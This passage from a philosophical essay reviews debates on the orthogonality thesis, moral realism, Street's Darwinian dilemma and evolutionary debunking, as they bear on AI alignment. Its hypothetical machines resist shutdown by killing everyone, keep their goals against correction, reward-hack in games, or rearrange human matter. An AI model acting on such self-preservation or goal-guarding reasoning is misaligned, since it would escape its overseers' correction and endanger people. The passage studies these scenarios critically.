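Müller and Cannon give the example of a superintelligent machine that wants to win at the board game Go. It might work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. They ask why it couldn't also realize that killing everyone is bad, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. They think it is arbitrary to suppose it could have the first two thoughts but not the others.

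Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could consider all these thoughts but might reject some. A more intelligent mind is less likely to accept false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", then the claim that killing everyone is bad is false if killing them doesn't change the number of wins.

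Häggström also explains why the machine would rarely change its goal after reflecting on it. A paperclip maximizer might consider whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It would still judge both goals by how many paperclips they would produce, and keeping its current goal will usually produce more. He allows exceptions, such as when another agent makes a threat or an offer. In his main example, a more powerful machine threatens to smash the maximizer and destroy every paperclip it finds, but offers to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if the maximizer agrees to care about ecosystems. The maximizer then changes its goal because doing so will result in more paperclips.

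Häggström and Petersen disagree about why an agent would revise its final goals. Häggström suggests that people try out different goals because they don't know clearly what they want, and he expects that a superintelligence wouldn't have this confusion. Petersen thinks any machine with a complex goal would have to work out what it wanted, however intelligent it was.

The dispute between Häggström and Müller and Cannon depends on whether "bad" and "better" can have a meaning that is independent of the machine's goal. Häggström accepts that his reply might fail if they can. But he thinks the machine would reliably act morally only if three claims were all true:

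- There are objective moral truths.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that learns them will act on them.

He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it holds. If it does hold, he says, a superintelligence couldn't keep a final goal of maximizing paperclips, so he can't answer Müller and Cannon merely by stipulating that it has that goal.

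A machine that acted on objective morality might still be dangerous to us. Bostrom considers the possibility that morality requires creating as much pleasure as possible. Human brains are an inefficient way to do this, so a moral machine might rearrange our matter into something that felt more pleasure. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which we keep the Milky Way and the machine uses the other hundred billion or so galaxies to create pleasure.

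### Whether knowing what is right would move it

*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, an online essay, is more optimistic about the three claims. Its author is about 85 percent confident in moral realism, and thinks a fully rational agent would stop pursuing paperclips for the same reason that Parfit's man, if fully rational, would start caring about Tuesdays. The author argues that a machine able to take over the world would know calculus, and that it would be strange if it could discover mathematical facts but not moral ones. We can imagine a brilliant creationist and still expect a superintelligence to accept evolution, so in the author's view, being able to imagine a brilliant mind that only wants paperclips doesn't show that a superintelligence would be like that. The author gives the orthogonality thesis a probability of nearly 50 percent.

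One reader answered with an analogy from geometry. People long took Euclid's parallel postulate for granted, until mathematicians found consistent geometries without it. Similarly, there might be consistent moralities that start from different axioms, and a machine might understand ours without accepting it. A realist could reply that consistency isn't enough, since physicists can still investigate which geometry describes the space we live in. But physicists can take measurements, and it is hard to say what would play that role in ethics.

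Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, allows that a superintelligence might be better than anyone at answering moral questions. This doesn't conflict with the orthogonality thesis, which is about goals, not moral reasoning. If the machine wants only paperclips, learning that it ought to stop making them doesn't give it a motive to stop.

Motivational internalism says that a sincere moral judgment necessarily motivates. Dung argues that this doesn't guarantee that a superintelligence would have a motive to act morally, because internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment, not a prediction about what such judgments cause. If a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, a strong internalist would conclude that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which, as Dung says, isn't comforting.

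The internalist's conclusion does affect whether the machine has moral knowledge. If the machine can't sincerely judge that killing is wrong, there is something it doesn't know, so Müller and Cannon could say that it isn't superior to us in every domain. Dung replies that it lacks the right motivation, which is not a lack of intelligence. The essay's position therefore differs from Dung's on whether intelligence alone can produce a new final goal. According to the essay, an agent that had wanted only paperclips would realize, when it first felt pleasure, that pleasure was more worth bringing about than paperclips. On the view Dung defends, reasoning motivates an agent only if it serves a goal the agent already has.

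Dung reports that in a 2020 survey, 65 percent of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 41 percent towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27 percent would hold both. The real figure is probably lower because realists, Dung notes, are more likely than others to be externalists.

Dung also appeals to how engineers train current AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to score as high as possible on whatever measure its designers choose. A system playing a video game may go round in circles forever because it collects points that way, and a more capable system can be just as good at something equally pointless. This suggests that skill and goals can vary separately. But Dung accepts that some measures may not work for training a system to solve a wide range of real-world problems.

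### Street's Darwinian dilemma

If moral truths are stance-independent, human approval is at best evidence of them, and the quality of that evidence depends on why people approve of some things and not others. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that realists can't satisfactorily explain how evolution's influence on our values relates to stance-independent truths about value.

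Street begins with the influence of natural selection. People in very different cultures think that they should help their own children before strangers, return favours and punish those who deliberately do harm. Ancestors with the opposite tendencies would have left fewer descendants. Street thinks natural selection shaped our moral opinions indirectly. It gave us simpler tendencies, such as a pull to protect our young, which chimpanzees seem to share, and our considered judgments grew out of these. If we had evolved more like lions, men might often feel called on to kill other men's children, and the mothers might not hold it against them.

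A realist has to say whether these influences were related to moral truth. If they weren't, most of our moral beliefs are probably false. Street says we would then be like sailors who set out for Bermuda but let the wind and tides determine their course. They would reach it only by great luck.

If the evolutionary influences on our moral judgments were related to moral truth, the realist has to say that natural selection favoured ancestors who could recognize that truth. Street thinks this is a poor scientific explanation. An animal clearly benefits from noticing a fire or a predator, but it is much less clear how it would benefit from noticing an independent moral truth. A simpler explanation is that parents who felt they should care for their children did care for them, and so left more descendants. This would have happened whether or not the feeling was correct. The same kind of explanation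 also covers tendencies that many of us now reject, such as treating outsiders worse than members of our own group.

If Street is right, realists should expect very little moral knowledge from the maximizer's forecasts. The maximizer could predict the verdicts of people who had evolved like lions just as accurately as ours, but it couldn't learn from the forecasts which set was closer to the truth. Forecasting what people would approve of after reflection wouldn't solve the problem. Street argues that when we reflect on our values, we test some of them against others. If natural selection distorted the values we started with, it also distorted the ones we use for the test.

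Street's own view avoids the dilemma. If our attitudes determine what is valuable for us, and natural selection shaped those attitudes, it is no coincidence that we value what is valuable for us. Yudkowsky's account seems to avoid it in the same way, because it takes the word "right" to refer to a standard that comes from human minds. Street doesn't count such theories as realist, even if they hold that the word refers to the same standard in every possible situation, because other creatures could use a word of their own in the same way for their own standard and would have missed nothing.

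The more closely morality depends on human attitudes, the more a predictor can learn about it by studying people, but the harder it is to explain why morality should bind a paperclip maximizer. Kantians would avoid this trade-off if their argument worked, since the maximizer could then discover morality by thinking about its own agency.

### How realists reply

Some realists suggest that moral knowledge is a by-product of other abilities. Natural selection didn't favour ancestors who were good at astrophysics, yet people can do it. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* briefly makes this argument, saying that evolution gave us general powers of reasoning and we used them to work out morality. Street answers that astrophysics extends simpler abilities to learn about our physical surroundings, which were useful to our ancestors. The realist has to identify a simpler ability to recognize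 moral truths and explain how it arose. She thinks such an ability is no more likely than the human eye to have appeared by accident.

Pain seems to be an easier case for realists, since it is hard to believe that agony is bad only because of our attitudes. Street points out that after taking certain drugs, some patients say they still feel the same sensation but no longer mind it. If "pain" means only the sensation, it isn't obviously bad for someone who doesn't mind it. If it means a sensation the person dislikes, its badness depends partly on an attitude.

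A realist could accept that badness depends on dislike in this way and claim only that agony is bad whatever anyone *believes* about it, since disliking a sensation isn't a belief about value. We might then learn by feeling agony that it is bad, without a special moral sense. But this argument covers only a small part of morality, and it doesn't show that the maximizer, which may never have felt anything, has a reason to spare others pain.

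David Enoch has developed another reply, in which a third factor explains why our beliefs and the moral truth overlap. If survival is good, natural selection pushed many of our beliefs towards the truth by leading us to value what helps us survive, and our ancestors did not have to recognize any moral facts. But this explanation assumes that survival is good, which is the kind of belief that Street's argument calls into question. Realists can answer that we also have to trust our senses when we explain why they are reliable.

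This leads to the complaint that Street's argument proves too much. The teaching handout *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes the common response that the same reasoning would undermine realism about reasons for belief. It is much harder to accept that what we have reason to *believe* depends on our attitudes. A row of fresh footprints is evidence that someone has walked past, whether or not we care about evidence. Street accepts that her argument extends this far, and defended the extension in 2009. Evers (2015), in *Street on evolution and the normativity of epistemic reasons*, argues that neither side of the extended dilemma threatens realists much.

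T. M. Scanlon's realism avoids the original dilemma differently, by not requiring natural selection to have tracked moral truths. But *Reason monolithism* (2023) argues that his view faces another version of the same problem.

### Predicting values that evolution may have distorted

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, examine what evolutionary debunking arguments mean for people who want AI systems to act on human values. They compare these arguments to discovering that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. Your belief may still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Someone who perfectly predicted what people would say about baobabs after taking the pill would have learned about the pill's effects without learning where baobabs are native.

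Many debunking arguments are less sweeping than Street's. Some philosophers use them only against selfish values, the desire for retribution or the preference for our own species. The predictor's forecasts could then be good evidence about other moral questions, just as the slaveholding town was reliable on most subjects but not on slavery. But to use the forecasts this way, the predictor would have to know which values natural selection had distorted, and it couldn't learn that from people's verdicts alone.

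Copying people who think carefully about the problem may not help either. Dale and Saad point out that a machine that learns by imitation will learn to respond well to debunking arguments only if the people it imitates do. The experts disagree about how to respond, and what they have written is too little and too imprecise to train a large model reliably. Telling the machine to follow the true moral theory, whatever it is, faces the same problem, because if an argument debunks all our values, it also undermines the engineer's judgment that this is the right instruction to give.

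These arguments can also affect theories that base morality on human attitudes. Suppose an act is wrong exactly when people would condemn it if they were fully informed, and nearly everyone now thinks it is always wrong to waste food. Full information includes the evolutionary history of that belief. If people would abandon the belief after learning its history, wasting food isn't always wrong. Predicting what fully informed people would approve of therefore requires predicting how they would react to learning where their values came from.

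Dale and Saad don't claim that any particular debunking argument succeeds. They would rather a powerful machine changed its values too little than too much, because a mistaken change could be catastrophic. They suggest giving power to a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which could act only if most or all of its members agreed.

They also warn that an AI trained to take debunking arguments seriously might apply them to its own values, since it would know that humans helped choose those values. The maximizer could probably ignore such an argument. Even if it acquired its goal because a company wanted to sell paperclips, it can want paperclips without believing they are valuable.
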